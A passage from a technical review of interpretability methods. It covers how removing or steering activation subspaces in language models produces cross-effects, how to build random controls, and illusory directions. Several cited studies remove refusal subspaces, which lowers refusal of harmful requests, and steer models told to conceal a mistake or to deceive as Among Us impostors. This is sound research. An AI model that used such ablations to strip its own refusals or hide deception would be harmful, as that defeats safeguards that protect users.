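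This kind of measurement could resolve the ambiguity in the refusal matrix. If removing the policy subspace lowers refusal of harmful requests by weakening the model's representation of them, the component of the activations in the harmful subspace should shrink in later layers. If the two subspaces only feed the same readout, that component should stay about the same while the refusal score falls.

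### How well overlap predicts cross-effects

Sharma and colleagues correlated the residualised overlap of each pair of refusal categories with the size of the cross-effect, across the last 12 layers. They also re-estimated each subspace from resampled prompts, to see how stable it was. The overlaps in this table are for the eighth layer from the output:

| Model | Correlation between overlap and cross-effect | Average overlap with other categories | Average overlap with the same category, re-estimated |
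|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

In a straight-line fit, overlap accounts for about 18% of the variation in cross-effects in Llama, 3% in Gemma and 5% in Mistral. Correlations were similar in two of the larger models, at about 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 for Gemma-3-27B, but Mistral-Small-24B showed a different pattern. Each correlation for the smaller models uses 240 points from only five categories and 12 neighbouring layers, so it is less certain than one from 240 independent points would be.

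The last column of the table helps explain why the correlations are low. In Mistral, a category's subspace resembles its own re-estimate hardly more than it resembles the subspaces of other categories. The researchers call the subspaces stable because re-estimated versions overlap hundreds of times more than random ones would, but sixty pairs of prompts may be too few to locate the subspaces accurately. Overlaps this noisy could not predict cross-effects well even if the true overlaps did.

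The correlation also depends on how much of the decision subspace the researchers remove before measuring overlap. In Llama it is 0.54 after they remove one direction, 0.43 after two, 0.32 after three and 0.02 after four. Sharma and colleagues think that removing more than two directions deletes real structure. The correlation may instead have come from decision-related directions that the smaller removals left behind.

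The answer might be clearer for concepts that differ more than five kinds of refusal do. *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measures the overlap between sentiment, expressions of depression, and political leaning in five models. It represents each concept with a conceptor, a filter that multiplies the component along each direction by a gain between 0 and 1. The gain is r/(r + λ), where r is the variance along the direction and λ is a constant. With λ = 1, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90% of its component and one with variance 0.25 keeps 20%.

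The comparison used the 20 directions with the highest gains and averaged the overlap over layers. Sentiment and depression overlapped by 0.221 to 0.332, while political leaning overlapped with the other two by 0.035 to 0.182. Sentiment and depression were the closest pair in all 168 combinations of model and layer, a much more consistent ordering than the refusal categories showed.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues predict the effect of removal by subtracting these overlaps from one. Deleting the 20 political directions would leave, on average, 81.8% to 96.5% of the squared length of another concept's directions, while deleting the depression directions would leave 66.8% to 77.9% of sentiment's. The researchers didn't carry out the removals or measure any behaviour. The loss might fall mostly on directions that carry topic or wording, since a conceptor keeps whatever varies most in the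 sentences used to build it.

Nadaf shows that a high overlap can mislead in this way. Nadaf built a separate writing-style subspace from each of four fields (medicine, finance, sports and code), and these overlapped by 0.801, compared with 0.513 for the persona subspaces. Formal and casual writing differ in much the same way in every field, so the higher figure is not evidence that style matters more to behaviour than persona does. With the four fields combined, the persona and style subspaces overlapped by only 0.182.

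Geometric overlap has therefore been a poor predictor of cross-effects in the experiments so far. Removing the deception subspace from Gemma changed refusal of harmful requests by 6.99 and refusal of sexual content by 7.55, although the overlaps were 0.09 and 0.69 respectively. A second behaviour may change even when the overlap is low, and knowing that the overlap is high isn't enough to predict the size or even the sign of the change.

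But these experiments are also a poor test of whether overlap predicts cross-effects. Overlap should predict them best when each behaviour is read out along its own direction, and most of the studies measured several representations through one decision. A better test would measure behaviours with different outputs, such as refusal and sycophancy, and remove the same subspaces whose overlap it reports. It would also need subspaces stable enough that each resembles its own re-estimates more than it resembles the others.

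## Tests on networks whose overlap is known

In the refusal experiments, nobody knew in advance whether the categories' representations shared directions. When removing one subspace affected a category whose own subspace barely overlapped with it, the ablation may have revealed sharing that the angles missed, or the effect may have had another cause. To find out how far to trust ablation, researchers need networks in which they already know whether representations share directions. Several recent studies come close, though their networks are mostly small.

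### A colour with its own dimension

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short vector and reconstructs the input from it. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, trained autoencoders on colours, each described by its amounts of red, green and blue. The compressed vector has four or five coordinates and a length of 1. During training, Fraser and Wielopolski pulled the vectors of examples labelled "red", fewer than 0.1% of all examples, towards the first axis.

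In one design, nothing kept other colours off the axis, and cyan, the opposite of red on the colour wheel, came to depend on it too. In a second design, they also pushed every colour away from the axis, so that only red had a reason to use it. After training, they deleted the axis by setting to zero all the weights that write to it or read from it. In the first design they also tried removing red from the activations instead. These are the increases in reconstruction error:

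| Colour | Shared axis, red removed from activations | Shared axis, weights deleted | Reserved axis, weights deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey and white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Replacing red with a random colour would give an average error of 1/3, so deleting the weights removed red almost completely. Deletion also gave the right answer about cyan, which failed only in the design where it shared red's axis.

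The activation edit did not reveal that red and cyan share an axis. The main text describes the edit as ordinary full ablation, which should have erased cyan along with red. According to an appendix, however, it acts only on activations with a positive component along the axis, and cyan's component is presumably negative. A one-sided edit can therefore give a cross-effect of zero even when two concepts lie at opposite ends of one axis and have a geometric overlap of 1.

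Deletion also worked for a concept with two dimensions. Fraser and Wielopolski confined vivid colours to a plane, then deleted the plane. The error rose by 0.16 to 0.33 for the four vivid colours they list, but did not rise for black, grey and white.

The table shows results for one of the 60 networks trained for each design, the most selective of those that also did well on other criteria. Selectivity here is how well similarity to red predicts the error (as an R²), rather than a ratio or difference of effects. For the reserved axis, it was 0.98 in the chosen network but averaged 0.86 over all 60, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so reserving a dimension during training doesn't always produce a clean separation.

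### Two languages in one network

In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained one-layer transformers to do arithmetic in two artificial languages that share no tokens. The main task was addition with numbers that wrap around after 112, so that 112 + 3 = 2. For each language, they averaged the activations for each of the 113 possible answers and kept the eight directions along which these averages varied most. They call the space spanned by these directions the language's answer subspace.

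They measured the overlap between the two subspaces separately from the ablations, but didn't plant it. The average cosine of the principal angles was 0.944, compared with 0.211 for random subspaces. The definition of geometric overlap used so far averages squared cosines, which would put the first figure between 0.89 and 0.94 and the second at about 0.06.

They then removed one of four subspaces from the activations of the language they were testing, keeping the average activation unchanged. The intact networks were almost always right. These are the losses in accuracy, averaged over 20 networks:

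| Subspace removed | Before the MLP | After the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| The language's own | 0.958 | 0.992 |
| The other language's | 0.928 | 0.989 |
| The same language's, from an independently trained network | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Random | 0.001 | 0.001 |

This cross-effect is more convincing than those in the refusal matrices, where every column measured the same choice between two words. Here each language has its own output tokens, and only the output weights come after the second site, so a shared decision in later layers can't explain the loss there.

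The third row is less informative than it looks. There is no reason to expect separately trained networks to use the same directions, and their answer subspaces overlapped hardly more than random ones (an average cosine of 0.216). Removing one is therefore much like removing a random subspace. A harder test would use two separate representations that are both active in the same network, but this experiment has no such pair.

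Ablation also couldn't show whether the two languages used their shared subspace in the same way. After training on addition alone, the activations for matching answers had an average cosine of 0.015. Multiplying every number by the same constant leaves sums correct (3 + 4 = 7 becomes 6 + 8 = 14), so the two languages can both add correctly without representing 7 in the same direction. When Riemenschneider and Frank added a second task, finding the larger of two numbers, only one matching of numbers between the languages remained possible, and the cosine rose to 0.843. The loss from removing the other language's subspace fell only from 0.989 to 0.979.

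This difference affects behaviour. They trained a classifier to recognise sums equal to zero in one language and tested it in the other. It scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, in the networks that had learned only addition, and 77.8% in those that had also learned the second task. Two representations can therefore occupy the same subspace, and fail together when it is removed, without sharing a code.

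Riemenschneider and Frank also varied the number of directions they removed. These are the results for the networks trained only on addition:

| Directions removed | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between the two subspaces | 0.577 | 0.833 | 0.944 | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| Loss before the MLP | 0.296 | 0.601 | 0.928 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Loss after the MLP | 0.564 | 0.874 | 0.989 | 0.992 | 0.993 |

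The loss rises gradually and is nearly complete at eight directions, about the number that the answers occupy. The smaller loss at two directions may not be due to the lower overlap there, because removing a language's own two leading directions might also leave many answers intact. The paper reports that control only for eight directions. The curve for the other language needs to be compared with the curve for the language itself.

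### Changing only the angle

In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) came closer to controlling overlap directly. They showed images of black and white dots to 12 image-recognition networks and found one subspace for the number of dots and another for the proportion that were white. They then distorted the activations so that the smallest principal angle between the subspaces changed by up to 15° in either direction, in steps of 5°.

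At each angle, they trained new linear decoders to read the two quantities from the activations. They then removed all variation along one quantity's subspace and measured how much the other quantity's decoding error increased. On average across the networks, this increase shrank as the angle grew, while the decoders' accuracy before the ablation hardly changed.

The result could have been different. If the decoders had cancelled all interference between the two quantities, as probes can in principle, removing one subspace would have done no harm at any angle. The angle mattered because the fitted decoders evidently didn't cancel all of it.

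In a second experiment, Cho and colleagues kept the angle fixed and increased the spread of activations among images with the same numbers of black and white dots. The decoders became less accurate, and the ablation did more damage. Two networks with the same angle can thus have different cross-effects because one has noisier representations.

They also compared networks that had received different training. Here are four versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Its number subspace has only one direction, so the geometric overlap is the squared cosine of the angle:

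| Training | Angle | Overlap | Added error in number (dots) | Added error in proportion (steps of 1/6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8° | 0.99 | 3.22 | 0.26 |
| Photographs with labels | 31.6° | 0.73 | 1.97 | 0.34 |
| Photographs without labels | 46.8° | 0.47 | 1.13 | 0.28 |
| Computer-generated patterns | 58.3° | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.36 |

Damage to the reading of number falls steadily as overlap falls, but damage to the reading of proportion doesn't. Across the eight versions whose decoders worked well enough to test, the rank correlation between angle and damage is −0.93 for number and about +0.4 for proportion. In the other 11 pretrained networks, the correlations are −0.89 and about +0.1. Perhaps the proportion decoders rely mainly on directions far from the number subspace, in which case the smallest angle between the subspaces would be a poor predictor of damage to them.

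Every ablation in this study was complete, so the curves have angle rather than dose on the horizontal axis. Cho and colleagues also added the decoders themselves, so the experiment tests how geometry affects a linear readout. It doesn't show whether the networks' own classifications depend on number or proportion.

### Damage that grows with similarity

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, edited weights instead of activations. An engram is the physical trace of a memory in a brain, and they use the word for the part of a network's weights that supports one concept. They estimate it separately in each layer as

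W⁺ = WΣ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

where W is the layer's weight matrix and † denotes the pseudoinverse. Σ⁺ records how strongly images of the target class activate each direction in the layer's input, and Σ⁻ records the same for all other images. Subtracting W⁺ from W deletes the concept.

One test used an image classifier with 100 classes in 20 groups of five similar ones, such as a group of trees that includes maple and oak. When each class was deleted in turn, accuracy on the other classes in its group fell by 0.80 percentage points on average, and accuracy on classes in other groups hardly fell. Within a group, the loss grew smoothly with the cosine similarity between the average activations of the deleted class and the class being measured.

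This ordering is expected if similar classes share more of the network. But the size of the damage is a poor measure of how much they share, because the formula is designed to remove less of the directions that other classes use. In the simplest case, if images of maples contribute 9 units of squared activation along a direction and all other images contribute 1, the edit removes 90% of the layer's response to that direction. If maples contribute 1 and the others 99, it removes 1%. The edit therefore removes less of a direction that maples and oaks both use heavily than of one that only maples use.

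The relation to similarity is also partly built in, since the edit and the similarity scores both come from the network's activations. Kwon and colleagues report the test at one edit strength, so a smooth relation across pairs of classes can't show whether damage to oaks would rise gradually or suddenly as more of the maple engram is removed.

### Swapping and removing can disagree

Removing a component may not reveal that a decision depends on it, even in a network whose workings are completely known. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) compares removal with activation patching, which replaces a component's value on one prompt with its value on another. In the paper's simplified model, several components each add a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream, and the decision depends on whether a weighted sum is positive.

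If a component contributes c_A to the score on prompt A and c_B on prompt B, patching it from A into B changes B's score by c_A − c_B. Removing it changes B's score by −c_B. The patching effect also depends on c_A, which can vary independently of c_B, so the size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other.

Suppose the score is the sum of two components minus 4, and the network answers "yes" if the score is positive. Both components are 5 on prompt A and 1 on prompt B:

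| Intervention | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | −2 |
| Patch one component from the other prompt | 2 | 2 |
| Remove one component | 1 | −3 |
| Remove both components | −4 | −4 |

Patching either component into B changes its answer from "no" to "yes". Removing either one alone doesn't change the answer to either prompt, so a researcher who used only single ablations might conclude that the decision doesn't depend on these components. Khemais proves that such cases exist with two or more components, and notes that they look like self-repair although nothing in the model compensates for the loss.

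The opposite mistake is also possible, because a cross-effect from ablation may come from a component that is always active and has nothing to do with the difference between the prompts. If a component adds 4 to the score on each prompt, patching it changes nothing, but removing it lowers both scores by 4.

A strength sweep doesn't fully solve the problem. Removing a fraction f of one component from prompt B gives a score of −2 − f, which moves further from "yes" as f increases, so the answer stays "no" at every dose. On the calibrated scale of Ahmad and colleagues, this ablation raises the dose from +1 to +1.5, which strengthens the signal for "no" instead of removing it. Patching corresponds to a dose of −1. Researchers who want to know whether behaviour B uses a component should therefore try both ablation and patching.

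The theorem assumes that removing one component leaves the others unchanged. In a transformer, removing an attention head also changes the input to the MLP in the same layer. Khemais measured this interaction in 39 ablations of small transformers trained on an artificial task. The larger the interaction was, the worse the simplified model predicted the edited network's behaviour, with a rank correlation of −0.83. The first 14 ablations suggested a clear cut-off below which the simplified model works, but the other 25 didn't confirm it.

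### What remains untested

Together, the colour and bilingual experiments support the basic inference at full dose. Removing a direction or subspace that two representations share can destroy both, and removing one that belongs to only one representation can leave the others intact. The number experiment supports the prediction for intermediate cases, at least on average and for linear readouts.

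None of these studies tests whether a strength sweep measures overlap correctly. That would require varying f or s, plotting the effect on a second behaviour, and comparing the slope or onset with a known overlap. Fraser and Wielopolski give a formula for removing an adjustable share of red, but report no sweep. Kwon and colleagues edited a face-reconstruction network at seven strengths, and glasses, hats and fringes gradually disappeared while the faces stayed recognisable. They show this in a series of pictures but give no scores for either the target or the rest of the face.

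There is even less evidence on language models. In Llama-3.2-1B, Kwon and colleagues tested 20 edit strengths, from 0.05 to 1, to find the one that best removed a set of facts the model had been trained on. They report results for the best uniform strength, 0.6, and for a version with a different strength in each layer, but not the full curve across strengths. At 0.6, the model kept about 88% of its score for general usefulness. The full curve might have shown whether the model began to forget the facts and lose usefulness at the same strength.

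Small networks also lack some features that make sweeps hard to interpret. No layers follow the last site in the bilingual experiment, so none can compensate for the loss, and the number decoders read the activations directly. A large language model has dozens of layers after a typical intervention, and these may compensate, rescale the activations or feed several representations into one decision. Success on small networks is necessary but not sufficient for trusting the method.

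A better test would be to train a language model on two behaviours with different outputs, at several known overlaps, and remove each behaviour by increasing amounts. Choosing the training data carefully wouldn't be enough to set the overlap. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, trained small networks on an artificial language in which they set how much a word, its grammatical class and the particular combination of the two affected the next token. Even when the combination had no effect of its own, nonlinear networks represented a tiny one that was distinguishable from zero in 45% of runs, compared with about 5% expected by chance. In these networks, narrower hidden layers also made words and classes share more of their directions.

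Houghton and colleagues performed no ablations, so their study doesn't test the method, but it shows that a network's geometry can differ from the structure of its data. To test the method on a network whose overlap is known, researchers would have to constrain the subspaces during training, as Fraser and Wielopolski did, and then measure the angles between them before starting the sweep.

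## Telling shared representation from general damage

Researchers who know how much two representations overlap may still not know why intervening on one changes behaviour that depends on the other. A strong enough intervention impairs almost everything a network does. For example, when a large vector is added in one direction, normalisation weakens the signals in all perpendicular directions, so two behaviours with nothing specific in common can both fail.

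The intervention can also damage an ability that many tasks need. If steering makes a model lose track of the question half the time, its arithmetic accuracy might fall from 80% to 40%, whatever concept the steering vector represents. In a cross-effect matrix, this drop would look like evidence that the concept and arithmetic share a representation.

### Three ways to match a random control

The usual safeguard is a matched random control, which repeats the intervention with random directions. If random directions change behaviour B as much as A's direction does, the change in B is not evidence of sharing. But researchers can match the random directions in several ways.

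Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions and typically lie 64 units from their mean. Their component along a random direction is then about 1 unit (64/√4,096), while their component along a concept's direction might be 10. Ablating the concept's direction would therefore change the activation ten times as much as ablating a random one, even though both ablations have rank 1. To match the size of the change, a researcher could subtract 10 units along the random direction, although this adds a signal instead of removing one. She could instead match the variance removed, either by ablating about 100 random directions or by ablating one direction chosen at random from those along which activations vary most.

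| Control | Explanation it tests | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Push of equal length (norm) | Any push this long would have the same effect | How much activations normally vary along the direction |
| Equal number of directions removed (rank) | Losing this many dimensions is enough | How much of the activation the ablation removes |
| Equal variation removed (variance) | Losing this much variation is enough | Which information the directions carry |

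Matching the variance gives the strictest test of an ablation, but it has drawbacks. A control that removes 100 directions to match the variance no longer matches the rank. A control that removes a single high-variance direction probably removes something meaningful, such as topic or language, so its effects may be specific too. Most studies match only the rank, as Sharma and colleagues did when they found effects 147 to 319 times as large as those of random ablations.

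### Two behaviours that random directions leave alone

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, tested whether one direction controls the language a model writes in, using random pushes of the same length as a control. For each layer, Srivastav computed the directions along which activations on parallel sentences varied most and chose the one that best separated English from Chinese. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, Srivastav steered by five times the average distance between the languages along that direction. Steering from English towards Chinese produced text in which 99.4% of the characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random push. Steering from Chinese towards English lowered the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.1%, while a random push lowered it only to 86.6%.

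Differences this large rule out the idea that any push of that length changes the language. However, random pushes did make some larger Qwen models drift noticeably towards English. Srivastav also found that steering towards English worked over a wider range of settings than steering away from it, in all eight combinations of model and language pair that included English. These models may default to English when disturbed. An increase in English is therefore weaker evidence for a specific direction than an increase in Chinese, and researchers should compare it with the increase that random pushes cause.

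Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ran a similar test with ablation. Asked to write something mildly unkind, Llama-3.3-70B sometimes asks a clarifying question instead of answering. Jalal-Kamali found the difference of means between these two responses on 50 requests, removed that direction at all 80 layers, and tested the model on 50 others, then swapped the two halves:

| Responses that asked for clarification, out of 50 | No ablation | Fitted direction removed | Random direction removed |
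|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Second split | 23 | 5 | 23 |

Removing the random direction changed the wording of 42 of the 50 responses in the first split and 44 in the second. Jalal-Kamali concludes that the random ablation did affect the model but left this behaviour intact.

The changed wording is weak evidence that the control was strong enough. As in Jeong's experiments, the model always chose the most probable next token, so a tiny disturbance could have changed the whole text. The median activation at layer 40 had a length of 12.1 in 8,192 dimensions, so ablating a random direction there removes only about 0.13 units. In a separate steering sweep at that layer, the smallest push Jalal-Kamali tried was 3 units, which lowered the rate of clarifying questions from 40% to 16% in one direction and raised it to 50% in the other. A fairer control would subtract as much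 along a random direction as the ablation removes along the fitted one.

Both studies also apply the control only to the targeted behaviour. To interpret a cross-effect, a researcher needs to know how much the random intervention changes the second behaviour, which may be more fragile than the first.

### When random directions work almost as well

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which random directions had nearly the same effect as the chosen one. The researchers switched off attention heads in 11 models until a classifier trained on patients' speech labeled the model's answer as resembling aphasia, the loss of language after a brain injury. They produced 54 impairments, some resembling aphasia in general and others resembling Broca's aphasia (broken grammar) or Wernicke's aphasia (fluent but meaningless speech).

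They then tried to reverse each impairment, either by removing the direction for that kind of aphasia from the residual stream or by pushing activations away from it. An impairment counted as reversed if the classifier no longer assigned the answer to the target type:

| Outcome | Matching aphasia direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Impairments reversed by removing one direction | 53 of 54 | 50 or 51 of 54 |
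| Pushes that reversed the impairment | 95% | 91% |
| Pushes that restored fluent, healthy-sounding speech | 9.7% | 5.2% |

Nearly all the "reversals" were further damage. After the researchers removed the matching direction, the classifier labelled 52 of the 53 answers as garbled machine text and none as healthy speech. On the stricter measure in the last row, removing the matching direction succeeded almost twice as often as removing random ones, but still rarely.

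The result differs from Jalal-Kamali's partly because the search method made these impairments fragile. It kept the smallest set of ablated heads it could find that held the classifier's probability above 0.5, so in most cases restoring any one head brought the probability back to 0.5 or below. A random disturbance could easily do the same. The test also measured the loss of a pattern, which damage can cause in many ways, and producing a pattern is harder. When the researchers steered intact models with a vector as long as the average activation, the general aphasia direction produced aphasia-like speech in 41 of 176 settings (23%), and random directions did so in 27 of 528 (5%).

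The same kind of direction can look specific when researchers try to create a behaviour but not when they try to abolish one. Most cross-effects in ablation studies are losses, so they need the stricter control.

The researchers note that their pushes are matched in length but their removals aren't. The mismatch is probably large, because the general aphasia direction was close to the direction along which the transcripts' activations varied most (average cosine 0.88 to 0.96), so removing it takes away far more than removing a random direction does. Of the answers that no longer matched the target type, 34% were fluent after removal of the matching direction, compared with 74% after removal of a random one. Removing the matching direction also made 20 of the 54 intact models' answers fail the fluency check. Removing a control direction matched for variance might have done just as much harm.

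### Measuring the damage

Researchers can also measure damage directly, by recording the model's coherence and its scores on unrelated tasks at every dose. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, show that these measures can disagree. They told models to conceal a mistake from a user, then steered them towards honesty in three ways:

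- **Uniform steering** adds the same vector to every token's activation.
- **Target steering** changes only activations on the dishonest side of a threshold, moving them to a fixed value on the honest side.
- **Mirror steering** also changes only those activations, but moves each by an amount proportional to its distance from the threshold.

For each method, they chose the setting that gave the most honesty while keeping coherence within 10% of that of an unsteered model told to be honest. Another language model scored honesty and coherence from 0 to 100. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B:

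| Steering | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 94 | 82.2% |
| Uniform | 75 | 89 | about 69% |
| Target | 77 | 87 | 65.8% |
| Mirror | 62 | 89 | 78.9% |

Coherence is nearly the same for all three methods, but target steering lowers the MMLU score by 16 points and mirror steering lowers it by about 3. A model can write fluent text while losing much of its ability to answer questions, so a coherence check alone would miss most of this damage.

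Their cross-entropy measure has a different weakness because it falls when the steered text becomes more honest, as well as when it becomes more natural. They computed it on the first 50 tokens of the steered text, using an unsteered model told to be honest. For target steering, it was lowest near the setting in the table, which lowered the MMLU score by 16 points. Cross-entropy on ordinary web text rises roughly with the square of the steering strength when that strength is small. It is a better measure of damage because showing the targeted behaviour doesn't lower it.

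Researchers can misread a result if they overlook damage. Herbster and colleagues also steered the impostors in a version of the game *Among Us*, where impostors need to deceive the other players to win. The other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with target steering and to 80% with mirror steering. The paper attributes this to honesty rather than worse play, saying that neither method measurably reduced the model's abilities. That is hard to reconcile with the 16 points the model lost on MMLU under target steering, and worse play would also make the impostors lose more often. The rise to 80% is better evidence of honesty because mirror steering did much less damage.

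Scores on unrelated tasks are also hard to interpret, because the intervention may be larger on those tasks than on the behaviour of interest. Herbster and colleagues explain that in Llama many neutral tokens fall on the dishonest side of the threshold, so target steering changes activations that are unrelated to honesty. The drop on MMLU therefore depends partly on where MMLU questions fall relative to the threshold. Researchers should report the size of the intervention on each set of prompts alongside the scores.

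A low score can also come from a narrow failure. Srivastav gave Qwen 3.5-2B 200 easy science questions while steering it towards Chinese. Moderate steering lowered its accuracy from 92.0% to 80.5%, but 26 responses had no valid final answer. Among the other 174, accuracy was 92.5%. Moderate steering had apparently impaired the model's ability to format an answer but not its knowledge. With strong steering, every response contained Chinese and none contained a valid answer, so measuring only the use of Chinese would have missed the damage.

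Repetition can also occur without a matching fall in entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens). In late layers of the same model, strong steering towards English caused severe repetition and a sharp fall in entropy, while steering towards Chinese caused repetition without the same fall. Researchers therefore need to measure repetition separately, as they do with perplexity.

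### Equal strength, equal effect or equal damage

After measuring damage, researchers have to decide which doses to compare. Equal strength is a poor choice because directions can differ in how much effect they have at the same strength, even when they represent the same concept. When Srivastav matched two language directions for the size of the change to the activations, the chosen direction switched English to Chinese in 24.5% of cases, and the difference-of-means direction did so in 11.2%.

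Suppose a researcher wants to know whether behaviour B shares more with concept A or with concept C. She steers against each and records the self-effect, the cross-effect on B and the fall on an unrelated test:

| Invented scores | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against A: self-effect | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Against A: cross-effect on B | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Against A: general damage | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
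| Against C: self-effect | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Against C: cross-effect on B | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Against C: general damage | 2 | 8 | 32 |

At s = 2, steering against A lowers B by 8 points, and steering against C lowers it by 6. But steering against C has only half the self-effect at that strength. At an equal self-effect of 20, the cross-effects are 8 for A and 12 for C, so C now seems to share more with B. However, the general loss in that comparison is 2 points for A and 32 for C. At an equal general loss of 2 points, the cross-effects are 8 for A and 3 for C, so A again has the larger effect on B.

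Pushes in random directions can help show how much of the drop in B comes from general damage. Suppose random pushes that lower the unrelated test score by 2, 8 and 32 points lower B by 3, 6 and 12 points. General damage then accounts for all of C's effect on B. A's effect on B is 5 points larger than general damage would cause when the unrelated score falls by 2, and 10 points larger when it falls by 8, so only A shows evidence of sharing something specific with B.

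Random pushes may have to be much longer than A's to do the same damage, and then the control no longer matches A's pushes in norm. Matching on damage can also hide real sharing if the unrelated test depends on A, because part of the measured damage is then a specific effect of removing A, which the comparison wrongly subtracts. Using several unrelated tests reduces this risk.

The choice of damage measure also matters. On Llama, uniform and mirror steering both score 89 on coherence, and uniform steering produces more honesty (75 compared with 62), so anyone matching on coherence would prefer uniform steering. But it does about four times as much damage on MMLU as mirror steering.

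### Directions that already mix concepts

A random control cannot show whether the researcher has found the right direction. Suppose two disorders shift activations in separate directions, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), but patients with either disorder also speak hesitantly, which shifts activations 2 units along the third axis. Subtracting the average activation for healthy speakers from the average for each disorder gives the vectors (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), which have a cosine of 0.8. Steering along either vector produces hesitant speech, and removing either vector removes most of the other. Both would probably pass a random control, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space has almost no component along the third axis.

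The aphasia vectors show this pattern. Those for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia have a median cosine of 0.79 to 0.90, depending on the model and task, and both are close to the general aphasia direction. With that direction removed, their median cosines were −0.65 to −0.41. The researchers describe the remaining parts as pointing away from each other, but this is partly a result of the subtraction. In the example, subtracting the average of the two vectors leaves (0.5, −0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which are opposites, although the disorders themselves are perpendicular. With four equally common and perpendicular types, the remaining cosine would be −0.33.

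Removing the common part also changed the number of layers at which the vectors produced the target type. Of the 176 layers tested, the number rose from 25 to 94 for Wernicke's aphasia and fell from 78 to 29 for Broca's aphasia. A cross-effect between the full vectors would therefore be weak evidence that the two types share anything beyond what all aphasic speech has in common.

Jalal-Kamali's direction may also partly represent ambiguity in the request, not just the decision to ask for clarification. A probe on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B predicted whether the model would ask for clarification with 87% balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%. A probe on a much smaller Llama model, which had not written any of the responses, reached 72%. Jalal-Kamali attributes this to ambiguity in the requests that any competent model would detect. The directions from the two halves of the data had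 a cosine of 0.82, so the estimate is fairly stable, but a mixed direction could be equally stable because both halves contain the same mixture.

The refit check tests whether an ablation removed enough, not whether it removed too much, so it doesn't detect this problem either. As a better control, a researcher can steer only along the direction for the suspected extra concept, such as ambiguity or hesitant speech, and see whether the cross-effect remains. She can also remove that component from A's direction, as Nadaf did with the assistant direction, and repeat the sweep.

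### Dormant pathways

A direction can also change behaviour through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x and y, and later layers read only y. The activation is (4, 1) on prompts with concept A and (−4, 1) on prompts without it. The paper calls x causally disconnected, because it carries information about A but doesn't affect the output, and y dormant, because it affects the output but is the same on every prompt.

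The direction (1, 1)/√2 combines them. If we patch a prompt without A by replacing its component along this direction with the one from a prompt with A, both coordinates increase by 4. The activation becomes (0, 5) and the output rises from 1 to 5, as if the direction represented A. The x coordinate determines how far the activation moves, and the resulting change in y changes the output.

A graded sweep doesn't expose the problem. Removing a fraction f of this direction from (4, 1) gives an output of 1 − 2.5f, which is a straight dose-response line. A random direction in a large space would contain little of x or y and have almost no effect, so the combined direction would also pass a comparison with random directions. The illusion can also make A and B appear to share a representation. If two searches find directions for A and B that each combine a different disconnected direction with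 the same dormant one, the two directions they find have a cosine of 0.5, and intervening on either can change both behaviours.

The danger is greatest when researchers search for a direction that changes the output. In the example, the difference of means is (8, 0), which has no effect. Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find an apparently meaningful direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small, even though that layer contributes little to the task, indirect object identification. They found similar cases in factual recall. An MLP's hidden layer is especially prone to this illusion because it has more dimensions than the MLP's output, so changes along many directions have no effect. They argue that the residual stream, where most of the sweeps described so far were done, is less prone to it.

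One way to detect the illusion is to split a direction into the part that the MLP's output weights map to zero and the part that affects the MLP's output, then patch only the second part. If most of the effect disappears, the direction depended on information that the network was not using.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test can reject a correct direction. They use a toy network from the original paper that turns an input x into the hidden vector (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals x. The third coordinate carries the signal to the output, and patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. The part of this direction that the output weights read is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it raises the output only to 1.8, which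 is 20% of the full change.

This result depends on leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its reduced length of about 0.45. Wu and colleagues say that the original code rescales such vectors to length 1. Patching along the rescaled vector gives an output of 5, the full effect, although they expect rescaling to make the loss larger. The same is true of (1, 1, 0)/√2, the kind of direction the test should reject, because the network has only one output and the part that the weights read always lies along the same line. Without rescaling, the test ranks the two directions the wrong way round, since the illusory one keeps 40% of its effect. This toy network is too simple to show whether the test works in a real MLP layer.

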